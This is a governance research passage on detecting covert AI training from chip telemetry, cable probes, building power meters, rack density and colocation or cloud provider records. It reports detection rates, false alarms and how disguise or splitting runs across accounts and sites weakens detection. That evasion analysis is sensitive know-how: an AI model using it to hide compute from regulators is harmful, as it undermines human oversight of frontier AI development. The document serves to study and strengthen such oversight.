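NVIDIA's chips have built-in counters that report measurements such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier that uses 30 seconds of readings to predict whether a chip is training a model.

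The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Each chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day, so a chip doing no training would still cause about 88 false alarms daily. An inspector would have to wait for repeated flags, which helps only if the errors don't keep coming from the same few workloads. The classifier also worked on new hardware, with accuracy above 99% on a chip model that Rahman and Tajdari had left out of its training data.

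They also tried 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. It detected 92% of training on average when the kind of disguise was missing from its training data. It did worst against an evader who knew how it worked, detecting between 43% and 87%. When disguised runs used several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because every large run uses many chips, but the experiment tested no more than eight, and a 5 MW site has about 3,600.

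Software under the owner's control reads these counters. A cloud company that checks its tenants runs that software itself, so it can trust the readings. But an owner hiding its own training run could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the method would then need tamper-resistant hardware.

A meter outside the chip avoids that problem and can also record power use that the counters miss. The two researchers used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's power at the wall socket during 49 workloads. In ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, so the counter was accurate. Some disguised runs used far more power elsewhere in the computer, and only the plug recorded it.

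### A probe on the supply cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, so their measurements did not rely on the owner's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings a second. The traces cover 17 language models, each in inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on language models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for labeling every trace as training.

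The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the software changes the model's parameters at the end of a step. During this brief phase, which inference lacks, the chip mostly moves data in memory and so draws less current. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, which is below the probe's full speed but far faster than any meter at a building's power connection is likely to record.

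Gargiulo and Kulp tried four kinds of disguise, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each kind after leaving that kind out of its training data. It caught at least 99% of traces for three of the kinds and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the optimizer update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%.

These classifiers were less accurate on another researcher's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two of them to new traces from an H200. One classified every trace of prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads a request, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed a disguised training run. The classifiers' accuracy evidently depends on the data they learned from, but these results don't show that they are useless, because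 the two studies used different equipment and workloads.

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The owner declares what a chip will run, an inspector records that work, and software flags anything that differs from the recording. Kimpson tested it on 23.4 hours of measurements from one chip. On a separate test day, the software caught all 188 episodes of disguised training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also flagged other kinds of undeclared work, so an alarm meant only that the declaration was wrong. The method suits a site with a short list of permitted tasks. A colocation hall, where many tenants change their work without telling anyone, would need a much longer list, and Kimpson did not test the method on such a list.

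Probes on individual chips would also take a lot of work to install and guard. A 5 MW site would need thousands of them, or probes on a random sample of chips that the owner could not predict. Neither study tested whether one probe could cover several chips.

### Simulating a building's power

A single meter at the power connection would cover all the chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from such a meter at a training site, so they simulated them. They started with Ko and Zhu's model of alternating computing and exchange phases. As a share of peak power, the run draws

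computing: 1 + Δ₁ + noise

exchanging: 1 − Δ₂ + noise

where Δ₁ varies around 0 and Δ₂ around 0.3, with new values in every cycle. The length of cycle *i* in seconds is

Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ · gᵢ · (1 + ξᵢ))

Here f₀ is the run's base frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, and ξᵢ is a random timing error of about 10% that changes with every cycle. Kimpson and colleagues added gᵢ, a slowly drifting term that stays near 1 but can remain above or below it for dozens of cycles. Real runs drift because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anywhere from under a minute to several hours.

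The main training run takes 90% of the simulated site's computing power. Four small training jobs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. In the comparison version of the site, inference replaces the main run and the small jobs stay. Power for inference fluctuates irregularly, with short pulses as prompts arrive. The team deliberately made these fluctuations larger than they would be at a real site, where they partly cancel each other out. In this respect, the simulation probably made detection harder than it would be in practice.

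### Scoring a wandering rhythm

The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes. The detector cuts this trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly power varies at each frequency. The spectra are then placed side by side to form a spectrogram, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A steady training run appears as a bright straight line at its cadence, and the line bends if the cadence drifts.

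A 16-second frame can separate frequencies about 0.06 cycles per second apart, which gives 23 frequency steps in the range searched, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. The detector picks one step in each frame and joins them into a path across the spectrogram. It uses line tracking, a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research, to find the path with the highest score:

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

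- N is the number of frames, here 36.
- kⱼ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j.
- L(kⱼ, j) is the brightness of that point: the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in the same frame. A point at the median scores 0, and one ten times as strong scores 2.3. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in the site's load from looking like a line.
- |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of steps the path jumps between one frame and the next, and λ is the penalty per step, set to 1.
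- "max" means that the detector keeps the best of all possible paths. There are 23³⁶ of them, but a standard shortcut finds the best one without checking each.

Suppose a line is ten times as strong as the median in every frame. If it never moves, V is 2.3. If it shifts by one step 18 times, the penalties add up to 18, or 0.5 per frame, and V falls to 1.8. Random fluctuations also produce bright points, but at unrelated frequencies, so a path that joins them collects many penalties. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, which a line that never moves reaches if it is about 2.5 times as strong as the median. One inference trace in the study scored 0.73, below the threshold.

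### Detection rates and the slowest usable meter

Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 traces with a main training run and 200 without for each setting, and set the threshold so that 1% of the traces without a run triggered an alarm. The line tracker detected every training trace when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at 1.5, the largest drift they tried. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 and 23% with a drift of 0.4. One percent of 200 is only two traces, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be two or three times higher, even within the simulation.

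The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32% even with 20 readings a second, because when the load cycles once a second, each reading then covers a complete high and low. Half-second averaging preserves 64% of the swing at that cadence. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before sampling. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

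Instruments that fast already exist. The sensors that utilities use to monitor the grid report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026). An operator's own records, such as Meta's one-second averages, may be too slow.

The tracker also detected every run when the main training run took only 20% of the computing load, the lowest share tried. This is limited evidence that it could find a cluster inside a larger data center, because the other 80% was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. A more informative test gave half the load to unrelated computing, and three other classifiers still recognized all the training traces. Nobody has tested detection of a cluster that uses a fifth of the power in a hall otherwise full of ordinary servers.

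| Study | Sensor | Data | Training compared with | Result without special disguise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in the chip, one reading a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Inference, mining, rendering, scientific computing, idle chips | 98.9% detected, 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the supply cable, 10 million readings a second | 930 traces from one H200 | Inference and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% classified correctly |
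| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter, 20 readings a second | 200 simulated traces per class | Inference, with small training jobs in the background | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms |

### What hiding from the meter costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight methods of hiding training from the meter. Only one was effective, and in its strongest form it hid training in 73% of the five-minute traces. But a large run lasts weeks, so an investigator can combine many traces.

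The team compared each trace with 5,000 innocent ones. They calculated p, roughly the share of innocent traces that scored at least as high, and converted it into a weight, e = 1/(2√p). They then multiplied the weights of successive traces, with an alarm set to sound when the product exceeded 1,000. A trace with p = 0.25 has a weight of 1 and leaves the product unchanged, while a more suspicious trace raises it and a less suspicious one lowers it. A trace that outscored all 5,000 innocent ones would have a weight of about 35. Two such traces in a row would bring the product to about 1,250, so an undisguised run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

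The rule raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days. Within a day, it caught at least 87% of the runs that used the effective kind of hiding. For most of the rest, the evidence did not build up over time, so this rule would have missed them however long the meter ran.

Hiding also made training less efficient. In experiments with a language model of 30 million parameters, the kind of hiding that worked needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality, depending on the version. Better tuning reduced the lower figure to 81%. If the original range held for large models, the eight sites in the sizing example would become roughly 15 to 29, or the run would take about two to four times as long. Either would give investigators more to find. However, a model this small is weak evidence about a run thousands of times larger, and someone may find a way to hide that needs less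 extra compute. None of the eight attempts at hiding used batteries to smooth the power draw.

### Other loads that trigger the test

The score V measures whether a trace contains a persistent rhythm, and training is not the only cause of one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a program that goes through all the steps of training but discards the result
- a program that only calculates gradients
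- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a chip's power controller switching back and forth
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

They tested these loads on three classifiers, two of which used V along with other features of the trace. All three classifiers had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labeled at least 97% of the traces from each of these loads as training.

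A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because two loads with identical power traces look the same to any detector. More information about the site might solve it. Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies their own equipment produces and discard signals that match. An investigator could compile a similar list for a data center, but would need access to its equipment and would then miss any training run whose cadence matched a listed frequency.

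Permitted fine-tuning is harder to exclude, because its rhythm comes from real training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use limits the amount of hidden computation only weakly, so it is not much help in judging the size of a run.

### From simulated traces to real buildings

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to simulated AI inference. Kimpson and colleagues did not compare training with a factory, a crypto mine or a colocation hall with many kinds of tenants. Those sites make up most of the population that a dispersed run would hide among, and nobody knows their false-alarm rates. A factory's presses and welders might trigger the alarm, and so might one tenant's fine-tuning in a colocation hall. The other tenants' equipment could also obscure a real training run.

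The simulated training traces are also unconfirmed, because Ko and Zhu had no public data from the large new AI sites to compare with their model. The inference model has less support, since Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how the software works and did not check it against measured power. Measurements from one chip can't settle the matter. The cadence changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to exchange results with.

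Other data center models have not matched measurements well. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers affect the grid and found only two comparisons between a standard model and a measured event at a data center, both of which reported a mismatch. Those models predict how a site responds to a voltage drop, which is a different problem, but the mismatches are a reason to be cautious about any load model that has not been checked in the field.

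Some field evidence suggests that a computing rhythm can reach the grid. The utility Dominion recorded a data center load for about a year and found that it cycled roughly 0.4 times a second, according to Cheerla. Engineers first mistook the pattern for a grid stability problem. The frequency is within the line tracker's search range, so the tracker might well have flagged it. But Cheerla's catalog describes it only as a cycling load and does not establish that training caused it. In another case, Dominion recorded an oscillation of almost 15 cycles per second for about two hours, which the owner traced to the site's backup power equipment. That is too fast to trigger the tracker, but it confirms that a data center's electrical equipment can itself produce a rhythm.

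The tracker's search range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second may also be too narrow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of 0.2 to 3 cycles per second for the power swings of training. Some dispersed runs are slower still, such as Covenant-72B with its 40-second steps. The tracker can search lower frequencies if it uses longer frames. A 16-second frame contains 16 one-second cycles, but capturing 16 steps of 40 seconds would take almost 11 minutes, and 36 overlapping frames would take more than three hours. That is still short compared with a run of several months, but cooling equipment and changes in demand could also produce rhythms over such periods.

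### What a field trial would need

A field trial would have to measure real training at a site of 1 to 20 MW, with a fast meter at the power connection. A second meter closer to the chips would show how much the batteries and other electrical equipment smooth out the rhythm of training's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

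The trial's innocent sites should include ordinary data centers, mines and factories. Investigators should record each site for weeks, because equipment may produce a rhythm only on certain days. In Kimpson's chip measurements, for example, when the reference recording came from a single session, the software flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

The trial would also need many separate sites, since investigators can learn little about other foundries from a thousand traces recorded at one. If a test of 30 innocent sites produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of innocent sites trigger the alarm, investigators would need to test about 300 of them without a false alarm.

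They should also run known training at some sites to check that the detector still works. Kimpson found that a badly calibrated detector can raise no false alarms on permitted work and still miss all the hidden training, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that it works. The known training should resemble the cases that are hardest to detect, because a detector that catches an obvious run can still miss a disguised one.

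Utilities are unlikely to collect these data on their own at small sites. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to install fast recorders at computing loads. The companies must report their progress but face no penalty for doing nothing. NERC's proposed register of such loads starts at 20 MW, just above the range that matters here. Cheerla notes that Southern Company, a large US utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A 5 MW site could never exceed that limit, so the utility has little reason to check such a site.

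A trial with several linked training sites could test whether their cadences speed up and slow down together, which none of these studies examined. In a synchronous run they should, because every site waits for the slowest chip. Two unrelated loads might share a frequency by chance, but they are unlikely to drift in the same way for hours. An investigator could check whether the tracker's paths from different meters match. This would be much less useful for low-communication training, in which each site keeps its own pace between exchanges.

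## Rack power density as a sign of AI training inside a building

AI hardware draws far more power than ordinary servers do in the same space, and an investigator can check this without a fast meter. Rack power density is the power, in kilowatts, that one cabinet of computing equipment draws. Researchers also divide a site's power by the floor area of the computer room or of the whole building. A high value on any of these measures suggests that a building contains AI chips, but it doesn't show whether they are training a model.

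### Why AI racks draw so much power

The fastest copper links between chips work only over short distances, so engineers fit as many chips as possible into each rack. With its Blackwell generation, NVIDIA introduced racks in which 72 chips act as a single system, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin* that Amazon, AMD and Google also have rack-scale systems.

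A Blackwell rack draws up to about 120 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. The 0.2 MW per rack used earlier is higher because it includes cooling and other overheads. In 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a rack of the later Rubin Ultra chips would draw 600 kW, as DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports. NVIDIA planned to launch this rack, called Kyber, in the second half of 2027.

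That jump in density may come later than planned. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis says problems with a large internal circuit board have delayed Kyber to 2028, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Without the board, connecting the rack's 144 chips would take more than 20,000 copper cables and badly weaken the signals, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. NVIDIA denies any delay, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. The rack's power may also have changed, since NVIDIA showed a new version in 2026 without restating the figure, as Lockwood notes.

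### Thirty racks or five hundred

Most data centers are well below these densities. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators for the most common rack density at their site. The average answer was 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a few new sites where typical racks are above 30 kW. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW, from 28% of operators.

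A 5 MW site might have 4 MW of computing equipment, with the rest of its power going to cooling and electrical losses. About 30 racks would use those 4 MW at 130 kW each, slightly above the Blackwell figure, compared with 500 racks at 8 kW each. If Kyber racks do draw 600 kW, seven would be enough. With the generous allowance of 200 square feet per rack used earlier, the 30 racks and their supporting equipment would need about 560 square meters.

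An average over a whole hall can hide such a cluster. If a colocation facility with 500 ordinary racks added the 30 dense ones, its computing load would double, but its average would rise only from 8 to 15 kW per rack. An investigator would need figures for individual racks, or at least for each tenant's area.

### Power per square meter

In the EU register, the median site has 1,287 kW of installed IT power and the median computer room covers 1,593 square meters, which implies about 0.8 kW per square meter, though the two medians may come from different sites. The German averages give 1.1 kW per square meter.

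The European Commission's assessment, prepared by consultants, advises caution with these data and classes the power density of 80 sites as potentially unreliable, mostly because it was zero or implausibly low. The assessment accepts values from 0.02 to 200 kW per square meter, so it would not discard a training site's report because the power density was too high.

Guidi and colleagues divided the total capacity, including cooling, of each US hyperscale data center by its building's floor area. The median is 1.56 kW per square meter, and the middle half of sites fall between 1.11 and 2.14. The 30-rack example would draw 5 MW in 560 square meters, or about 8.9 kW per square meter, over four times the upper end of that range.

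Climate makes little difference to power per square meter. The median is between 1.54 and 1.60 kW per square meter in all three climate groups that Guidi and colleagues compared, so an investigator could not easily attribute a fivefold difference to the extra cooling a hot location needs.

### Estimating density from a bill and a floor plan

An outsider who knows a building's electricity use and floor area can estimate its density:

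average density = annual electricity use ÷ (8,760 hours × floor area)

A colocation facility in Saint-Denis, near Paris, shows how rough the result can be. In its public disclosure for 2025, Verizon (2026) reports 10.94 GWh of electricity use and a total floor area of 7,426 square meters. From these figures, an outsider would calculate an average draw of 1.25 MW, or 0.17 kW per square meter. The disclosure also gives two figures that outsiders normally lack, 6.69 GWh for the IT equipment and 1,430 square meters for the computer room. Density inside the room was therefore 0.53 kW per square meter, about three times the outsider's estimate. Including cooling and other overheads raises the estimate by 64%, but using the whole floor area lowers it by a factor of five.

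| Site | Power used in the calculation | Area used | kW per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centers, from medians | Installed IT power | Computer room | 0.8 |
| US hyperscale data centers, median | Capacity including cooling | Building | 1.56 |
| Verizon, Saint-Denis | Average IT draw | Computer room | 0.53 |
| Verizon, Saint-Denis | Average total draw | Building | 0.17 |
| Example with 30 training racks | Total draw including cooling | 560 square meters | 8.9 |

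The inputs can also be wrong. According to a note in Verizon's disclosure, an invoice correction raised annual consumption from 8.29 to 10.94 GWh, so an estimate from the original bills would have been 24% too low. Verizon also gives the installed IT power as 764 kW, which is exactly the IT equipment's average draw. It probably entered average draw by mistake, since equipment rarely runs at its full rated power all year.

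Mixed uses cause much larger errors. Suppose the 30 training racks occupy 560 square meters of a 10,000-square-meter office building, and the offices draw an average of 0.02 kW per square meter. The whole building would draw about 5.2 MW, or 0.52 kW per square meter, which is a seventeenth of the density in the training area and less than the density of the EU's typical computer room. But an office building of that size should draw only about 0.2 MW, so this one would draw 26 times the expected amount. The investigator should therefore compare the building with other offices, not with data centers.

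This comparison works less well for a factory. In the earlier example of a 2 MW cluster inside a 12 MW plant, a 20% error in the plant's expected consumption would be 2.4 MW, more than the cluster uses. If a training run lasts only a few months, monthly bills give a much better estimate than an annual total.

Without the bill, floor area remains a poor guide to power. Even for hyperscale sites, Guidi and colleagues' capacity model was off by 8 to 14 MW on average, depending on how they tested it.

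### Who can observe density

A colocation operator has to supply enough power and cooling for each tenant's racks, so it normally knows their power density. In the EU, public authorities can calculate a site's average density from its entry in the register without visiting.

An electrical inspector could recognize dense racks from the wiring. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, an 8 kW rack needs about 11 amps and a 130 kW rack about 180, so the cables and circuit breakers look very different. Future racks may be even easier to recognize if they use 800-volt direct current. NVIDIA is preparing an optional power rack of this kind for its Vera Rubin systems, and the research firm TrendForce expects wider use with Rubin Ultra, according to TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026). But inspectors check whether an installation is safe, and they have no obvious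 reason to report dense racks to anyone.

Suppliers of cooling and power equipment learn the planned density when they receive an order, often months before the racks arrive. A visitor could estimate the density only after the racks are installed, but would need no special instruments. If the visitor knows that the site draws 5 MW and counts 30 racks, they can work out that each rack draws well over 100 kW. Pipes carrying coolant to the racks would support that conclusion. The owner can refuse visitors, however, and many ordinary data centers do so for security.

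### Dense racks that do other work

Dense racks have many uses besides training. NVIDIA markets its Vera Rubin systems for every phase of AI, from the first stage of training to inference, and has described Kyber as built for growing inference demand. When Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which applications drove the densest racks at each site, 21% named generative AI training and the same share named inference. Ordinary business software, such as databases, was the most common answer overall. But for racks above 50 kW, the leading uses were scientific or engineering computing and AI training.

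Crypto mines can also have high power density. A dozen 3.3 kW mining machines on shelves the size of a server cabinet would draw about 40 kW. Someone with only an electricity bill and a floor plan could not tell the machines from AI servers.

Dense racks are also becoming more common. Bizo and Davis summarize the Uptime Institute's results by size, while AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, separately surveys average density. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports that AFCOM's average was only 7 kW in 2021.

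| Survey result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of sites' most common density (Uptime Institute) | 9 kW | 11 kW |
| The same, without high-density sites | 7.5 kW | 7.8 kW |
| Sites with any racks of 30 kW or more | 19% | 24% |
| Sites with any racks of 50 kW or more | 10% | 13% |
| Sites where 50 kW or more is typical | 2% | 3% |
| Average rack density (AFCOM) | 16 kW | 27 kW |

The AFCOM average may be higher partly because a few very dense racks raise a site's average without changing its most common density. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of operators. Both surveys show an increase, but the Uptime Institute's figures suggest that it comes mostly from a minority of sites and that typical racks elsewhere have barely changed. Donnellan and colleagues do not report colocation facilities separately, so these figures cannot show how common high-density colocation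 has become.

In the survey, only 3% of ordinary data centers mainly use racks of 50 kW or more. If 90% of training sites do, finding a site that mainly uses such racks would give a likelihood ratio of roughly 30 in favor of training. In 2025, when the share of ordinary data centers was 2%, the ratio would have been 45. The rise in that share could be chance, because 3% of the sample is only about 20 sites. If the investigator knows only that a site has some racks of this density, the ratio is about 7, down from 9 a year earlier.

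Even with a ratio of 30, many sites with dense racks would not be training AI. The middle estimate for the United States was 1,960 data centers of 1 to 20 MW. If the survey is representative of them, about 60 mainly use racks of 50 kW or more, and about 250 have at least some. Many of the 60 probably run inference on the same chips that a training site would use. Dense racks would be much more surprising in a building registered as a warehouse or factory, but the survey covers only data centers, so it can't be used to estimate how much more.

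### Training on racks of ordinary density

Training does not require dense racks. A 5 MW site in the sizing example has about 3,600 H100s, which would normally be in about 450 eight-chip servers. With one server per rack, each rack draws about 9 kW, close to the survey's typical figure. Some newer chips also come in smaller units, such as the eight-chip version of NVIDIA's Rubin that 2CRSi lists alongside the 72-chip rack.

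Spreading the chips out would require about 15 times as many racks as in the dense example and, if each rack took up the same floor area, a computer room 15 times as large. Distances across the room would be about four times as long, since they grow with the square root of the area. More of the connections would then have to be optical, which adds cost, and the chips would lose the very fast links that a 72-chip rack provides. An owner could still accept this for ordinary reasons. The Uptime Institute (2026) warns against focusing only on dense racks and liquid cooling, and argues that lower density can make cooling easier and more efficient.

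A lack of dense racks is much weaker evidence than their presence. If 90% of training sites had dense racks, finding ordinary racks would cut the odds of training about tenfold. If only half of the concealed training sites had them, it would only cut the odds roughly in half. Nobody knows the true share, and an owner who expected inspectors to look for dense racks would have a reason to choose ordinary ones.

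## What colocation operators know about their tenants' computing

A colocation operator supplies power to its tenants' own computers and lets the equipment into the building, so it can usually tell that a tenant has a large cluster of AI chips. It normally can't tell whether the chips are training a model. Colocation facilities made up 54% of the data centers that reported to the EU register, so about half of those sites have a landlord who could notice a cluster.

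### What the operator sees

The operator's file on a tenant starts with a contract that names a company, reserves an amount of power and sets a term. The operator mainly checks that the tenant can pay. If eight different companies signed for the eight sites in the sizing example, each operator would see an ordinary business customer and have no reason to connect it with the other seven.

Operators commonly meter the circuits that feed each tenant's racks to bill for electricity and prevent overloads. In an early 2025 briefing, Uptime Institute puts the actual power draw of IT equipment at 40% to 60% of its nameplate rating. A training cluster would draw a larger share, but so would a busy inference service.

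The operator learns more about the hardware from deliveries. A 5 MW site in the sizing example has about 3,600 H100s, or 450 eight-chip servers, each too heavy for one person to lift. They arrive through the operator's loading dock, and staff who see the labels or the installed racks can identify the model. Replacement parts keep arriving after that. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site of this size would have about 1.7 interruptions a day, and some of those need a technician to replace a component. The operator logs the technicians' visits and may have its own staff do the work for a fee.

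The operator also usually installs the cables that connect a tenant to telecom carriers, so it knows which carriers the tenant uses. A synchronous training run over dedicated fiber would require an unusual order of very fast links to other sites, but low-communication training would not. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploaded for about 70 seconds per round at up to 110 megabits per second, or about 1 gigabyte per round at most. At 68 rounds a day, that is up to 65 gigabytes, an average of 6 megabits per second. A medium-sized office could produce as much traffic by backing up its files.

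Colocation operators rarely measure their tenants' traffic. They don't manage it and have no easy way to collect the figures, according to Uptime Institute. They also have no login to the tenants' servers, so they normally can't see the software or data, or tell what the computing is for.

### What a cloud provider can add

A cloud provider owns the machines and rents out their use, so it has far better records than a colocation operator. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers already collect. Customers must request a specific type and number of servers for a set time. Providers monitor energy use, traffic between servers, and traffic in and out of the data center, and some also record how busy each chip is. They don't collect code or data, because that would violate customers' privacy.

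| Evidence | Colocation operator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company on the contract, payments | The same, plus internet addresses, devices and times of access |
| Power | By tenant or circuit | By server or cluster |
| Hardware | What staff see arriving or installed | Exact model and number |
| Chip use | Not visible | Hours rented, sometimes how busy each chip is |
| Network | Cables and carriers, seldom traffic | Traffic between servers and to the outside |
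| Code and data | Not visible | Not normally collected |

These records can be enough to recognize training when the customer isn't trying to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers. Each provider has only its own records, and none has records of computers a developer runs in its own building.

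A colocation tenant may itself be a cloud company. When Core Scientific hosts CoreWeave's chips at its former bitcoin mines, CoreWeave has the usage records for chips in Core Scientific's building, so an investigator would need to ask both companies. If the tenant is a developer using its own chips, only the developer has the usage records.

### The tenant data that European operators could not supply

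The EU's energy reporting scheme shows how hard it is to get information about tenants through their landlord. Besides electricity use, the scheme covers server and storage capacity and network traffic volume. Colocation operators have to collect these figures from their tenants, add them up and report the totals.

Uptime Institute called this duty "unworkable". Some tenants refused to provide the figures, arguing that no law required them to. Some also refused contract clauses that would have obliged them to. Operators could not check the figures they did receive. The European Commission's assessment gives similar reasons for the missing reports: tenants own the data, confidentiality clauses prevent operators from sharing it without consent, and some operators have no combined figures for the whole building.

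Reporting on power was much more complete. Of the 770 data centers that reported in the first round, 96% gave a usable figure for the electricity used by IT equipment and 94% for installed IT power. Those percentages cover every type of data center and leave out sites that reported nothing, so the rates for colocation operators may be lower. The figures still suggest that operators generally have power data, even when they can't describe the servers.

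Operators may not disclose the data they hold. At least two hyperscale companies told colocation operators to treat all reporting data as confidential in buildings where they were the only tenant. In such a building, the operator's electricity total is also the tenant's. Companies that own the servers don't always report fully either. Microsoft and Google submitted incomplete or incorrect forms for their own Dutch data centers.

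The server figures would have revealed less about AI than their name suggests, because the scheme's benchmark for server capacity does not capture the performance of accelerators, the class of chip that includes the H100. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) pointed this out before the rules took effect. Uptime Institute proposed measuring servers with accelerators in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Under that proposal, a site with 3,600 H100s would report about 3.6 million teraflops, and an official could find the largest AI clusters by sorting the register by that figure.

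Uptime Institute also wanted the companies that own the servers to report directly to the EU database. This would place the duty on those who have the information and make them liable for not reporting. It would also help an investigator, provided that the landlord still reported the building's power. The investigator could then question a tenant that declared few AI servers but used 5 MW.

### Finding a run split across cloud accounts

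Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to find a training run that a customer has divided among several accounts or companies. Their method first sorts individual workloads by three measurements:

- the total number of operations that the rented hardware could perform during the rental
- the number of operations per second
- the speed of the connections between servers

A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it as training. A workload that exceeds only one or two limits counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single workload, to also catch pieces of a larger run.

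The next step is to add up workloads that could be parts of the same training run. These are a customer's successive workloads, which could be one run that continues from saved copies of the model, and simultaneous workloads that exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer is inspected if the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

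In the sizing example, each of the eight sites performs about 1.25×10^25 operations, more than twelve times the limit of 10^24 for a single workload. The owner would have to split the training into over 100 pieces to keep each piece below the limit. But a limit this low also flags many innocent customers. At an H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, 116 chips reach 10^24 operations in 100 days, so a customer who rents 15 eight-chip servers for that long counts as potentially training. An inference service on the same servers gets the same score, because the method counts the operations the hardware could perform.

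Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be capable of frontier training, which would keep the number of inspections manageable. They ran no experiments, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also argue that a customer can't disguise a run by adding other activity, because this never reduces the computing or bandwidth the run needs. That argument is convincing for a single large workload but less so for many small ones, where the method depends on finding links between them.

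Data exchange is the main link between sites training the same model. Seferis and Fist expect a frontier run to remain detectable even if it communicates a thousand times less than usual, partly because the exchanges happen at regular intervals. Covenant-72B sent about 4,500 times less data than it would have by exchanging full 16-bit gradients after every step. A provider could still look for a burst every 21 minutes, but the volume alone would not stand out. Detecting training from its traffic fails if sites can train with almost no communication, for example by training parts of a model independently and merging them at the end. Researchers have tried this only at a small scale.

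The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. It groups workloads by customer, so providers need to find out who controls each account and share records with one another or with a regulator. The method would have to be adapted for colocation because a landlord could rarely measure how much data two tenants exchange, although it could calculate the first two measurements if it knew the number and model of a tenant's chips.

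### Proposals to identify customers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare cloud providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and keep records of them. Cloud providers could do the same for customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, apply the idea to any entity that provides access to "computing power and infrastructure". They also allow for including hardware suppliers and companies that train on their own chips. A colocation operator provides infrastructure but no computing power, so the definition doesn't clearly cover it.

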